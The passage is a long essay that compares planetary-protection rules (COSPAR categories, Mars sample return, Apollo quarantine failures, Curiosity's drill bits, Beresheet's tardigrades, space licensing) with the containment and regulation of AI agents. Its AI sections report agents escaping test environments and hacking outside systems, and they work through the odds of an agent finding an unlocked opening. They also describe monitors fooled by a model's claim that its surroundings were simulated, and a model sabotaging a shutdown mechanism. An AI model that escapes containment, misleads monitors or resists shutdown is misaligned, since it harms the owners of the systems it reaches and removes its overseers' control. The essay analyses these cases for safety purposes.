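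OpenAI has also built a central system for stopping models. *Control Room* reports that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. More importantly, OpenAI designed it to stop the models if it goes down. In September, the run continued because a shutdown mechanism had failed. Under the new design, a failure should stop the run, much as a spacecraft that breaks down before its course correction should miss Mars.

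### A contaminant that can search for a way in

The bacteria aboard an orbiter don't affect whether it crashes, so engineers can estimate the chance of an impact from the craft's orbit, fuel and reliability, and consider the number of bacteria separately. With an AI agent, the chance of an escape is connected to the harm that could follow, because a more capable model is more likely to find a way out and can also do more damage afterwards.

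Suppose a test environment has 1,000 possible openings, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of having been left unlocked by mistake. An agent that tries one at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting out. An agent that tries all of them succeeds if even one is unlocked:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

The chance is nearly 1 in 10 for a system that searches for a way out. The environment is the same whether or not the system searches, so a developer who estimates only how often its staff make mistakes could understate the risk almost a thousandfold. The OpenAI escape is evidence that this kind of searching happens in practice. In Anthropic's tests, the connection was already open, but the models still had to decide what to do with it.

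An agent's ability to interpret its surroundings can also prevent harm because an agent, unlike a spore, can be told that it has landed in the wrong place. Anthropic's internal model stopped its attack once it realised that the systems were real. When researchers gave Opus 4.7 clues that the attack was unauthorised, it became much less likely to proceed. Testers should therefore tell a model which systems it may touch and what to do if it reaches any others. The instructions in the four incidents probably made matters worse, because the false assurance that there was no internet access gave the models a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

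Even with good instructions, a model still needs to be isolated. When researchers restarted the internal model from a point before it had stopped, it usually continued the attack. In a recreation of a misconfigured test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These figures come from simulations, and the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The rates are still far too high to rely on the model's judgement alone.

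An agent's reasoning can mislead the systems that monitor it. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that nothing was real. Its newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably. Developers would be wise to include checks that ignore the model's explanations and use only facts, such as which network it has contacted.

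### Shutdown, recall and disposal

An off switch makes an agent easier to govern than a probe if the agent runs on computers its operator controls and somebody notices the problem in time. Thirty-five seconds is much less than the three minutes or more that a command takes to reach Mars, but most of the delay comes before the command. If OpenAI's new system had worked perfectly on 20 September, but a person had still taken 18 minutes to acknowledge the alert and then immediately decided to stop the model, the model would have kept running for nearly 19 minutes. An agent that takes a step every five seconds would take more than 220 steps in that time.

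Anthropic could have stopped its models at any point during the runs, which lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, but nobody did because nobody knew what was happening. The company did not find the January incident until August. Galileo's controllers knew where their spacecraft was, even though they had far less control over it than Anthropic had over its models.

An agent may also prevent its own shutdown. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 test runs, despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. That model is now old, but the finding is a good reason to keep the switch where an agent cannot reach it.

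Stopping an agent does not undo what it has done, just as switching off a lander does not remove its bacteria from Mars. Malicious software stays on a computer until somebody removes it.

Such repairs can begin only when the victims know about the intrusion. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government statistics site in June 2026 and that the authorities learned of it only in September. COSPAR's one-year deadline for reporting possible contamination would be far too long in such a case. An AI developer should warn affected organisations within hours if it can.

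Whether a model can be recalled depends on who holds it. OpenAI could abandon its escaped model because the model was on OpenAI's own computers. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't dispose of the model the way NASA disposed of Galileo while the spacecraft still had fuel. Before releasing the weights, the developer has to decide whether the model is fit for every place it might reach.

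Even an agent that has never caused trouble needs a disposal plan. Suppose a hospital ends a trial of an agent that schedules appointments, but nobody cancels the agent's password or its nightly tasks. The staff who understood it move to other jobs. Like a derelict orbiter, the agent could stay harmless for years and then cause damage when something around it changes, such as the layout of the appointment database.

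The hospital could follow Cassini's example and arrange for the agent to stop safely without a further command. It might give the agent a password that expires every month unless a named employee renews it, so that the agent loses access if everyone forgets about it. A useful agent could also stop working because the employee is on holiday, so the hospital would need a deputy who can renew the password and staff who can book appointments by hand.

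## Containment and release of samples brought to Earth

Controllers could dispose of Galileo and Cassini by sending them into Jupiter and Saturn, but a Mars sample-return mission is meant to bring rock back to Earth. COSPAR classes such a mission as a restricted Earth return, so its material must stay contained until it has been sterilised or shown to be safe. The same rule applies to any sample from a small body or icy world that is not cleared under the six questions.

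### From Mars to a sealed laboratory

COSPAR's guidelines cover the whole journey:

1. **Leave Earth clean.** A mission to the Martian surface must normally meet the Category IVb limits on the way out, which helps to prevent false positives.
2. **Break the chain of contact.** Nothing from Mars may reach Earth or the Moon unless it is sterile or sealed in. This includes dust on the outside of the spacecraft and any hardware that the dust has touched.
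3. **Keep the seal intact through landing.** The returning craft must not crash destructively.
4. **Test the sample.** Scientists look for life and biological hazards under strict containment.
5. **Decide on release.** Portions may leave only after those tests, or after a sterilisation process that scientists have shown to work. If the tests find something that reproduces and is not from Earth, the sample stays inside unless they sterilise it.

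Dust makes it hard to break the chain of contact, because it sticks to whatever collects the sample. *The Planetary Protection Strategy of Mars Sample Return's Earth Return Orbiter Mission* (Cataldo, 2023) describes how NASA and ESA planned to deal with this. An orbiter would catch a container of up to 30 sealed tubes in Mars orbit, shine ultraviolet light on its outer surface, and seal it inside a second vessel. It would then put both inside an entry capsule and discard the equipment that had caught the container. Engineers designed the capsule to land intact without a parachute, so that a parachute failure could not break the seal.

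Sunlight would also help inactivate microbes on outer surfaces and dust. *Biocidal Conditions in Low-Mars-Orbit Can Inactivate Bioburden on External Mars Spacecraft Surfaces* puts the time needed at a few Martian days. But researchers can run such tests only on microbes from Earth, and dust in a shaded crevice gets no sunlight.

COSPAR concedes that a universal test for biological hazards might not be credible until scientists have examined the sample for evidence of life, because they would not know what kind of organism to test for. McDonnell, Teece and colleagues (2026), in *Mars sample return campaign*, propose a three-step protocol to establish whether the sample contains microbes and whether they are, or recently were, alive. The protocol comes with a statistical framework for deciding when a sample may leave containment.

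Testing can use up rock that scientists want to keep, so they need to know how much a limited number of tests can show. If they find no life in 59 randomly chosen portions, and the test never misses life, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the portions contain any, because 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05. An untested portion could still contain life. Sterilising samples before they leave containment removes that risk, but it can also damage the chemistry that some scientists most want to study.

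### Why the limit is stricter for Earth

COSPAR imposes an "absolute prohibition" on destructive impact when a restricted mission returns to Earth. It is far more tolerant of impacts on Mars, accepting about a 6% chance that an uncleaned orbiter will crash there within 50 years.

Engineers cannot reduce the risk of releasing Martian material to zero, so ESA sets a limit on it. The chance of releasing even one unsterilised Martian particle of 0.01 micrometres or larger must be at most 1 in a million during the first 100 years after launch from Mars. A particle of 0.01 micrometres is smaller than any known virus. According to Stoll (2026), in *2025 ESF MSR study*, the advisers who proposed the probability in 2012 had recommended a size of 0.05 micrometres, less than half the diameter of the smallest known free-living microbe. ESA may still accept the release of one particle of up to 0.05 micrometres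 if aiming for the 0.01-micrometre limit would make containment less reliable overall.

The limit is 100 times stricter than the 1 in 10,000 for missions to icy worlds, and it also counts a much less serious event. A grain of sterile Martian dust on a car park would breach it if nobody had sterilised or contained the grain. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the escaped material contains a living organism, and a 1 in 100 chance that such an organism could do serious harm here. The chance of serious harm would then be:

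0.000001 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 1 in 100 billion

The last two factors are invented, and ESA does not let a team use factors like these to relax containment. A 2025 review considered something similar and found that the Perseverance samples were very unlikely to contain living organisms, because the rover cannot drill deep enough to reach material shielded from radiation. It still kept the limit, since nobody could rule out dormant life. Keeping the limit is sensible if the estimates are as poor as those for growth on Mars once were, because engineers can test a seal but not a guess about Martian biology.

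The rest of the difference comes from the stakes. Contaminating Mars would deprive scientists of evidence, whereas an accident on Earth could harm people who gained little from the mission and never agreed to it. The reviewers nevertheless call 1 in a million "a practical convention", and want research on whether recent pandemics have changed what the public will accept.

### When a spacecraft may not come home

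Under COSPAR's abandonment rule, a mission should give up its sample in two cases. The first is when new evidence shows that a body thought to be harmless needs restricted return, and the team can no longer assure a safe return. The second is when the team thinks containment has failed and cannot sterilise the sample. If the sample is already aboard, the spacecraft may not return to Earth or the Moon. Taking the sample to a space station orbiting either one would not satisfy the rule, because COSPAR treats Earth, the Moon and anything in orbit around them as a single environment.

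The rule works only if the spacecraft can still avoid Earth. In the design that Cataldo describes, the capsule would point away from Earth until a few days before landing, when managers would use what they had learned during the mission to decide whether to go ahead. Sarli, a NASA engineer, says the orbiter would release the capsule about three days before arrival. The orbiter would then steer past Earth and into an orbit around the Sun that avoided Earth for at least 100 years. The systems needed for this maneuver had to work even after two failures.

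Managers might face the painful decision to throw away decades of work because of a leak reported by a sensor they have good reason to doubt. They would be wise to agree before launch on which readings count as a failure. Separate approvals also help. An older NASA directive, *NPD 8020.7G*, required the planetary protection officer to certify a returning mission before launch, before the journey home, before entry, and before anyone released the material.

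Abandoning a return to Earth would be almost unthinkable with a crew aboard. COSPAR's definition of a sample includes dust that sticks to a spacecraft by accident, so the rule, if read literally, could strand astronauts whose cabin had picked up dust. COSPAR recommends quarantine for crews returning from Mars, but it does not address whether a government could refuse to let them land.

### What Apollo's quarantine achieved

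In July 1964, a conference of US scientists and government agencies recommended isolating everything that came back from the Moon. Under the original plan, a ship would lift the closed Apollo capsule aboard and connect it to a sealed facility before the crew got out. The National Research Council's *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002) describes how NASA abandoned this plan. In October 1966, planners learned that no aircraft carrier had a deck crane rated to lift the capsule with its crew in high seas, so the astronauts would have to climb out in the ocean.

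An interagency committee accepted the change because it expected the capsule's filters to clean the air on the way home. The committee had not taken loose Moon dust seriously, and when it raised the problem in April 1968, NASA was already committed to its mission plan. NASA also rejected a filter for the air that the capsule would vent during its descent, because the filter would have weighed about 30 pounds.

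*Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* (Carter, 2001) describes similar trouble at the quarantine laboratory in Houston. Carter is an archivist who once worked there. In a rehearsal in March 1969, no section of the laboratory completed its work without a break in containment. An inspector suggested testing the building with the bacterium that causes Q fever, which incapacitates people for days but rarely kills them. NASA managers objected, and nobody ever tested the building with live germs. Officials signed the last certificate of readiness less than 24 hours before Apollo 11 splashed down.

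The committee had little power to insist on anything better, because any action that affected the Moon programme needed the unanimous agreement of its member agencies, which included NASA.

After the astronauts returned, containment failed repeatedly. They found saltwater inside their isolation suits, so the suits had probably leaked. Time's August 1969 article *Space* reported ten contamination alarms, most of them false, and six workers who had joined the crew in quarantine, a number Carter also gives. The historian Dagomar Degroot, whose 2023 study the Deccan Herald summarised, found in the archives that 24 workers had been exposed. Degroot writes that the failures were "largely hidden from the public", though Time had reported some of them. After Apollo 12, a cut glove exposed 11 people, and others escaped quarantine by leaving before the guards arrived.

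The emergency plan had a worse flaw. NASA put human life ahead of quarantine, so it would have sent an astronaut to an outside hospital if he became too ill for the laboratory to treat. But a lunar disease might have caused that kind of severe, unexplained illness.

Degroot concludes that the quarantine "looked like a success only because it was not needed". Carter thinks the laboratory "functioned well", but considers it debatable whether it could have contained dangerous germs. Christopher Kraft, who directed NASA's flight controllers, called the programme "stupid" and blamed "a few scientists crying wolf". Kraft may have been right that the danger was far-fetched, but this does not contradict Degroot's claim that the quarantine would have failed if the danger had been real. The absence of an epidemic is no evidence either way, because a lifeless Moon would not have caused one even without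 a quarantine. The rehearsals and leaks are much better evidence, and they support Degroot.

A robotic return from Mars should be easier to contain than the Apollo missions were. The National Research Council points out that there would be no astronauts who could carry organisms or need protection, and no presidential deadline. NASA could also start preparing earlier. It identified the need for a lunar receiving laboratory only in 1964, and five years was barely enough time to get one ready.

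### Mars samples in 2026

Perseverance is still collecting rock on Mars, but nobody has an approved plan to bring it to Earth. The US Congress ended support for the existing return programme in January 2026 (Brown, 2026, *The programme to return Perseverance's rock samples from Mars was cancelled*). The last estimate put the programme's cost at about $11 billion and the samples' arrival in 2040. In November, NASA announced a new study of how to retrieve them, which will begin in January 2027 and deliver its final report the following winter (David, 2026, *NASA's New Mars Sample Return Effort Detailed*).

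China is much closer to flying its own sample-return mission, Tianwen-3, which it expects to launch in late 2028 (Cowing, 2026, *Possible News From The Committee on Astrobiology and Planetary Sciences Meeting*). If it keeps to that schedule, it will probably be the first country to need a working quarantine for Martian rock. ESA's limit of 1 in a million applies only to its own missions, and COSPAR's guidelines are voluntary, although a leak in one country could affect every other.

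### Releasing AI models in stages

AI developers also release new models in stages. OpenAI conducts one review before staff use a model and another before public release, and these resemble the certifications in NASA's old directive. The table lists the closest equivalents for a sample, which are inferred, and shows how the developer's options shrink as release proceeds.

| Access to the AI model | Closest equivalent for a sample | What the developer can still do |
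|---|---|---|
| Tests on isolated computers | Study inside a sealed laboratory | Stop or delete the model |
| Use by the company's staff | Work elsewhere in the same institute | Stop the model, then check everything it changed |
| Public use on the company's servers | Loans to outside laboratories | Withdraw access, but not undo harm outside |
| Publication of the weights | Giving away unsterilised portions | Warn people |

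A review before release does little good if everything passes it. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

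OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that its tests can stop a release. It is weaker evidence that the tests catch every dangerous model, just as finding one leaking glove in Houston did not show that the others were sound. Withholding the model did not by itself amount to abandoning it in COSPAR's sense, since a sample that fails its tests is still in the building. OpenAI came closer to abandonment in September, when it gave up training the model that had escaped.

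In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be safely released. Both companies had found such models hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold back.

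Keeping a model internal prevents criminals from renting it, and a company can withdraw it from a few thousand employees more easily than from the public. But Anthropic also argued that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and the Apollo laboratory supports this, since Moon dust reached workers inside it. A model that writes code for its developer, reads staff email and helps to train its successor has effectively left containment, even if no customer has ever used it. COSPAR would permit a dangerous sample to stay in a sealed cabinet, but it would not permit a space agency's own scientists to carry it around their workplace.

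A company that withholds a model should therefore decide separately whether its own staff may use it, and for what. If the model could endanger the public by deceiving its users, it could also deceive the researchers who rely on it.

### Is there a sterilised AI?

When tests on a rock are inconclusive, space agencies can sterilise it to kill anything that might be alive inside and still send geologists most of its minerals. AI developers also lack a universal test for hazards, so they would benefit greatly from an equivalent of sterilisation. Without one, they must either keep a model that might be unsafe contained or release it based on imperfect tests.

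Removing dangerous knowledge from a model is the most obvious candidate for an equivalent of sterilisation. For instance, a developer could train the model on data that excludes instructions for making pathogens. This might make the model much safer to release, but it is closer to cleaning than to sterilisation, because the model may work out some of what is missing and anyone with its weights can try to teach it the rest. It also does little about a tendency to deceive, which does not depend on a particular set of facts.

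A better equivalent is a product that people can use without the model that made it. Suppose a contained model finds a mathematical proof, and a simple, separate program checks every step. The developer can then publish the proof while the model stays isolated. Readers need not trust the model, because an invalid proof would fail the check however persuasive it looked. The proof file should still be in a plain format that cannot run as a program, and the developer should check it for hidden messages, much as engineers worry about dust on the outside of a sealed sample container.

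Most products are harder to check. A computer program can pass thousands of tests and still contain a back door, and a medical recommendation may take years to prove wrong. The method doesn't help a hospital that wants an agent to move appointments, because the agent has to act in the hospital's own systems.

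## Who authorises missions and what happens when rules are broken

COSPAR cannot fine an operator or stop a launch, so its limits on spores, crashes and returned samples bind an operator only if a government, a space agency or a customer makes them a condition of the mission.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states automatically responsible for private missions, as The Space Review's *The curious case of the transgressing tardigrades (part 1)* explains, so at least one government must answer for anything a private operator does in space. Responsibility is broader than liability, which is a duty to pay compensation. If a company's lander put bacteria into a Martian cave, its government would probably owe no compensation, but other states could still accuse that government of breaking the treaty.

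Governments therefore have a reason to pass the duty on. A NASA policy directive makes planetary protection mandatory for the agency's own missions, and the European and Japanese agencies have internal rules too. When NASA pays a company to carry instruments to the Moon, it can write similar terms into the contract. Neither method covers a company that pays for its own mission, so its government has to rely on licences, above all the launch licence.

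The pressure on governments is fairly weak, though. The treaty sets no penalty for harmful contamination, so a state that supervises its companies badly faces few consequences unless another state complains. Other states may not complain if the contamination only harms a search for life that might have found nothing.

### The officer and the paperwork

At NASA, the planetary protection officer applies the policy to each mission, and a team should consult the officer before departing from its plan. Catharine Conley, who held the post when Curiosity launched, said in an interview published by WFSU (2012) that this was "the standard practice" but did not always happen. She wanted teams to come to her first so she could finish her paperwork and show other countries that NASA was complying.

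COSPAR recommends that operators send it information at three points:

| When | What to send |
|---|---|
| Before launch | The planetary protection plan, for review and feedback |
| Within six months after launch | The procedures and calculations the team used |
| Within a year after the mission ends | The areas the craft may have contaminated |

Besides the microbe count, the reports should describe how the team cleaned the hardware and where its major parts ended up. If a craft was not meant to land, the report should state how close its parts were supposed to come to the surface. Teams behind Mars and icy-world landers, and those behind restricted returns to Earth, should also identify the kinds of microbes aboard. COSPAR makes the reports available in an open repository. It also recommends a longer set of internal documents, but does not necessarily expect to see them.

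COSPAR's policy doesn't state how many missions report on time. An outsider could estimate the number by comparing the reports in the repository with a list of launches. This would be valuable because failing to file a report breaks no law and attracts much less attention than a crash.

### Curiosity's drill bits

NASA first proposed Curiosity in 2004 in a category that would have let it explore places with ice or water. According to the Los Angeles Times' *If the Mars rover finds water, it could be H2 ... uh oh!* (2012), engineers had to sterilise every part that would touch the ground, including the drill bits and all six wheels. They sealed the three sterilised bits in a box that was to stay closed until the rover had landed, when the robotic arm would take them out one at a time.

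About six months before the launch in November 2011, engineers opened the box and fitted one bit to the drill. They worried that a rough landing could damage the mechanism for loading bits and leave the rover unable to drill. They did the work in a nearly sterile setting, and the team later tested all the bits for organic contamination.

NASA's procedures required them to tell Conley before opening the box, and they did not. Accounts differ on how late she found out. The Los Angeles Times reports that she found out shortly before launch, when it was too late to fix. In Scientific American's *NASA's Mars Rover Curiosity Had Planetary Protection Slipup*, she said the team had asked to depart from the plan "several months ago", which she still considered "very late in the game".

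On 1 November, 25 days before launch, Conley had the mission moved to a category that allowed Curiosity to touch Mars only where there was no ice or water. The National Academies' *Evaluation of Bioburden Requirements for Mars Missions* (2021) lists the mission in Category IVa, with other landers that do not look for living organisms. If the rover found water, it would have to study the water from a distance with its laser and other instruments.

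Conley told the Los Angeles Times that it was "not responsible for us not to follow our own rules", but told WFSU that the mission was "fully compliant". Both statements can be true, because the engineers had broken the procedure but the rover met the requirements of its new category.

The new category took away the permission that the mission was meant to gain by keeping the bits sterile. This was a sensible response to the danger, since a slightly contaminated drill matters much less in dry rock than in damp soil.

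The engineers may have made the right choice about the drill. David Lavery, a NASA program executive, defended it as a calculated risk, because water near the surface of Gale Crater was unlikely and a rover that could not drill would have been a serious loss. But if the engineers had asked Conley first, she might have found a way to mount the bit and keep it sterile, perhaps under a protective cover. By the time she could act, the practical choices were to restrict the mission or delay it, and a missed launch would have meant waiting about 26 months for the next launch window.

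### The tardigrades aboard Beresheet

The Israeli nonprofit SpaceIL operated Beresheet, the lander that crashed on the Moon on 11 April 2019. Israel Aerospace Industries built the lander, and SpaceX launched it from the United States. The Arch Mission Foundation, which sends archives into space as a backup of human culture, supplied a "Lunar Library" about the size of a DVD.

The launch partners knew about the library, but the foundation's head, Nova Spivack, said they did not know it also contained tardigrades, which the foundation had put in the resin and sealing tape. He disclosed this in August, four months after the crash. "We didn't tell them we were putting life in this thing," he told Mashable, explaining that space agencies dislike last-minute changes. The Space Review treats even the animals' presence as uncertain because Spivack's story kept changing.

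COSPAR's rules for a Moon lander required only documents and set no limit on living organisms, so the tardigrades might have been acceptable if somebody had declared them. COSPAR now asks for a list of materials from a lander at Beresheet's site, but even that list would probably not include animals sealed in resin.

The stronger charge is that the foundation hid the animals from the US government. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, reviews what a rocket will carry. SpaceIL applied for this review in February 2018 and received a favourable decision in July. *No Tardigrades Here*, a post on the space-law blog Ground Based Space Matters, describes the decision, which the blog obtained through a freedom of information request. The FAA noted SpaceIL's classification of the mission as Category II and planned to check its contamination controls before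 launch. The decision did not mention tardigrades.

The Space Review's *The curious case of the transgressing tardigrades (part 2)* explains that applicants must give the FAA complete information and report changes that matter to its decision. They would not have to report taping down a part to control its temperature, but they would have to report adding biological material to the tape. Anyone who knowingly conceals an important fact from a federal agency can face a fine and up to five years in prison. However, SpaceX was responsible for keeping the launch application accurate, and it apparently knew nothing about the tardigrades.

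Nobody had been penalised by the time TechSpot published *Failed Israeli lunar lander Beresheet had a secret biological payload*. The FAA was "looking into" the matter and the State Department declined to comment. The United States and Israel were both responsible under Article VI, but had little to repair. The lander was already wrecked, so nobody could restrict its mission as Conley had restricted Curiosity's.

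#### Whether the FAA could enforce the rules

The Space Review argues that COSPAR's rules became binding on SpaceIL when the FAA included them in its review. Ground Based Space Matters questions whether the FAA had this authority. Congress let the agency stop a launch that would endanger the public, property, national security or foreign policy. But in 1997 a House committee said that the agency could not regulate what a payload did between launch and re-entry. The blog also argues that the treaty's contamination clause applies to governments and would not bind companies unless Congress passed a law.

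The Space Review's second part makes a narrower and more convincing argument. The FAA cannot order the owner of a payload to follow a voluntary standard, but if the owner tells the FAA that it will follow one, that statement becomes part of the record and the owner must report any important change. This argument does not require the FAA to have any power over the Moon, but it does depend on the owner making the promise.

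In a case from the previous year, a regulator with clear authority imposed a fine. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio use, refused to license four tiny satellites from the startup Swarm Technologies because it feared they would be too small to track. Swarm launched them anyway on an Indian rocket and paid a $900,000 fine. A few weeks later it raised $25 million from investors, so the fine was less than 4% of the new funding. Having the satellites in orbit may have helped Swarm raise that money.

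The Space Review opposed punishing the whole industry for the tardigrades, for instance by charging every startup for decontamination. It favoured clearer instructions about what to disclose and some deterrent aimed at individuals. This is proportionate for one undeclared payload on the Moon. For Mars, where living cargo could do much more damage, inspecting the payload would also make sense.

### Private missions after launch

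A company launching a Mars lander from the United States would still need a launch licence from the FAA and a radio licence from the FCC. Article VI also requires continuing supervision, but it is less clear which agency would supervise the lander afterwards. The Office of Space Commerce's *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* (2026) concedes that lunar operations and other new activities in space fall outside existing legislative authority, and a private Mars lander presumably would too. Several Congresses and administrations have failed to agree on a solution, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026).

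The office proposes a voluntary Space Commerce Certification. A company would apply for each mission and normally receive a decision within 120 days, or 180 if agencies disagreed. The office would have to approve the application unless the company was unlikely to keep its commitments or the mission threatened safety, national security, or international obligations and foreign relations. Supervision after approval could consist of periodic statements from the company and limited reporting. The office could revoke a certificate, and other regulators might then take their own action.

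The proposal does not mention planetary protection. An agency could raise it as an international obligation, but would have to show in writing that the risk was "specific and compelling", that its proposed condition would work, and that no less restrictive measure would be enough. This nearly reverses the burden of proof under COSPAR's approach, where the operator must give a reasoned argument that the mission meets the objectives. It would be hard to show a specific and compelling risk to Martian life, because nobody has found any. NASA knows most about contamination, but its main role in the proposal is to protect the safety of government spacecraft.

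Certification could still be an improvement because one office would look at the whole mission, and the company would have to report important changes, such as new cargo. But a company that wanted less scrutiny could choose not to apply. The scheme is also new. According to the Office of Space Commerce's *Space Commerce Certification*, officials chose the first four companies for a pilot in November 2026 and are still collecting comments on the application form.

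The United Kingdom links planetary protection to licensing more directly. The UK Space Agency's *UK Launches Planetary Protection Technical Framework* (2025) announced guidance for anyone seeking an operator licence for a mission that interacts with another world. Applicants assess their own missions and discuss them with the Civil Aviation Authority, which regulates British space activities. A panel of experts from government, universities and industry may then advise the authority on a mission's category and requirements.

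A British company therefore knows which regulator to ask and which standard to read. But the framework is guidance used alongside existing law, and the panel starts from the applicant's own assessment. If a supplier secretly added tardigrades to a British lander, the applicant could submit an honest assessment that was wrong.

### Why operators usually comply

Space agencies have broadly followed COSPAR's rules for decades, though nobody could compel them to. The most convincing explanation is that they share the interest the rules protect. If NASA contaminates Mars, it may spoil its own scientists' next experiment. But people within an agency can have different priorities, as the engineers who opened Curiosity's box did. The Arch Mission Foundation, which wanted to preserve Earth life on the Moon, had even less reason to keep the surface clean.

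It also helps that few organisations can reach another planet, because they expect to work together again and an officer has time to examine each mission. This helps less when a single spacecraft has many suppliers, any of which can add something without telling the others.

Public funding makes it easier to accept delay and expense. A space agency does not lose customers to a rival by spending another month cleaning a lander, whereas Swarm had investors to satisfy. Finally, many missions comply because the rules require very little. A trip to Venus or most of the Moon requires some paperwork and no sterilisation, so a good record on those missions is weak evidence of how operators would behave if compliance were expensive.

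These explanations apply unevenly to AI. Only a few companies can train the most powerful models, and regulators can deal with each individually. But many businesses deploy those models, and anyone can run a model whose weights are public. Developers get little public funding, so one that delays a release may lose revenue to a competitor. Governments could partly make up for this by putting safety conditions in their contracts with AI companies, as NASA can in its contracts for private landers.

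The shared interest is harder to judge for AI developers. They have strong reasons to avoid a disaster, including the safety of their own staff and families, but weaker reasons to prevent smaller harms that fall mostly on outsiders, such as the companies whose systems their models entered during tests. Voluntary rules are therefore likely to work less well for AI than for planetary science, which makes enforcement more important.

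### Who can punish an AI developer

The European Union has the strongest of the powers compared here. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, which is large enough to matter even to a developer that expected to profit from breaking the rules.

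The EU's voluntary code of practice resembles COSPAR's policy, except that a regulator with its own powers stands behind the code.

The Commission may soon use those powers. Reuters (December 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December, after both disclosed that their agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) had already described the Commission's questions about how the companies contain and test their models.

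Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. The dispute resembles the one over the FAA, whose authority is clearest at launch and doubtful afterwards. The Commission's authority is clearest once a model is on the market, but at least two of the models that reached outside systems were internal research models. If the lawyers are right, the Act would not apply to incidents like these. A sensible exemption would cover research inside a closed environment and end when the model reached somebody else's computer.

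The US Congress is considering three major proposals but has passed none of them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. The table shows how they differ from one another and from the other forms of enforcement.

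| Source of the rules | Status in December 2026 | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models | Evaluations, limits on market access and fines |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Proposed | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Proposed | Approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
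| Companies' own commitments | In use | Whatever the company imposes on itself |

Schiff's approval requirement is the closest to a launch licence. It would give the government a clear point at which to refuse a release, but it would not by itself have prevented the test incidents, because a model can cause damage before anyone proposes to release it. The SAFE AI Act is better suited to those incidents, because evaluators inside a company could examine tests and training, and liability would give the developer a financial reason to protect outsiders. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, a long time given how quickly the models are improving.

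Companies' commitments are already in use, and they sometimes affect important decisions, such as OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. But a company that breaks its commitments also decides what happens next, and it can change the commitments. Conley was in a similar position because she worked for the agency she supervised, but she could point to a published international policy, which she used to restrict the mission. Outside evaluators can publicise a breach, but current agreements don't let them order a company to stop.

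Regulators will also need to learn about changes made after an approval, which neither Conley nor the FAA did in time. Suppose a hospital approves an agent that moves appointments, and the supplier later gives it a web browser so that it can check bus timetables. The change takes an engineer ten minutes, but it exposes the agent to malicious web pages, and nobody tells the person at the hospital who approved the agent.

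A rule requiring the supplier to consult the hospital would help only if the engineer remembered it. The hospital could instead tie the agent's password to an approved list of tools, so that any change to the list would suspend the agent's access until the hospital had reviewed the change. If the hospital then kept the browser, it could follow Conley's example and let the agent continue with less access to patient records.

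## How the rules are relaxed as knowledge grows

Conley could restrict one mission after its engineers broke a procedure, but a change to the rules affects every later mission. COSPAR wants the Panel to enable safe exploration, "not prohibit it". It expects to adapt its policy regularly as new results arrive, but someone has to decide when those results are good enough to justify a change.

A rule can be relaxed only when someone shows that it is unnecessary, or kept only while its defenders can show that it still helps. Requiring proof that a rule is unnecessary is safer when mistakes can't be reversed, but it may let a useless rule last for decades, because few people have a reason to spend years gathering that proof.

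New knowledge can also make rules stricter. In *COSPAR Work on Limits of Life and Performance/Probability-Based Assessment*, Doran and Olson-Francis trace how scientists set the temperature limit for special regions on Mars.

| Study | Coldest recorded growth | Limit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars working group, 2006 | −15°C | −20°C | 5 degrees |
| COSPAR colloquium, 2010 | −15°C | −25°C | 10 degrees |
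| Second Mars working group, 2014 | −18°C | −23°C | 5 degrees |
| Review of the 2014 report, 2015 | −18°C | −25°C | 7 degrees |
| COSPAR colloquium, 2015 | −18°C | −28°C | 10 degrees |

The record fell by three degrees and the limit by eight, so most of the change in the limit came from a wider margin. The limit for water activity stayed at 0.5 while the lowest value at which biologists had recorded growth fell from 0.62 to 0.585, so that margin shrank. Even when scientists agree about the evidence, they still have to choose how large a margin to leave for undiscovered organisms.

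### Icy worlds: publication first

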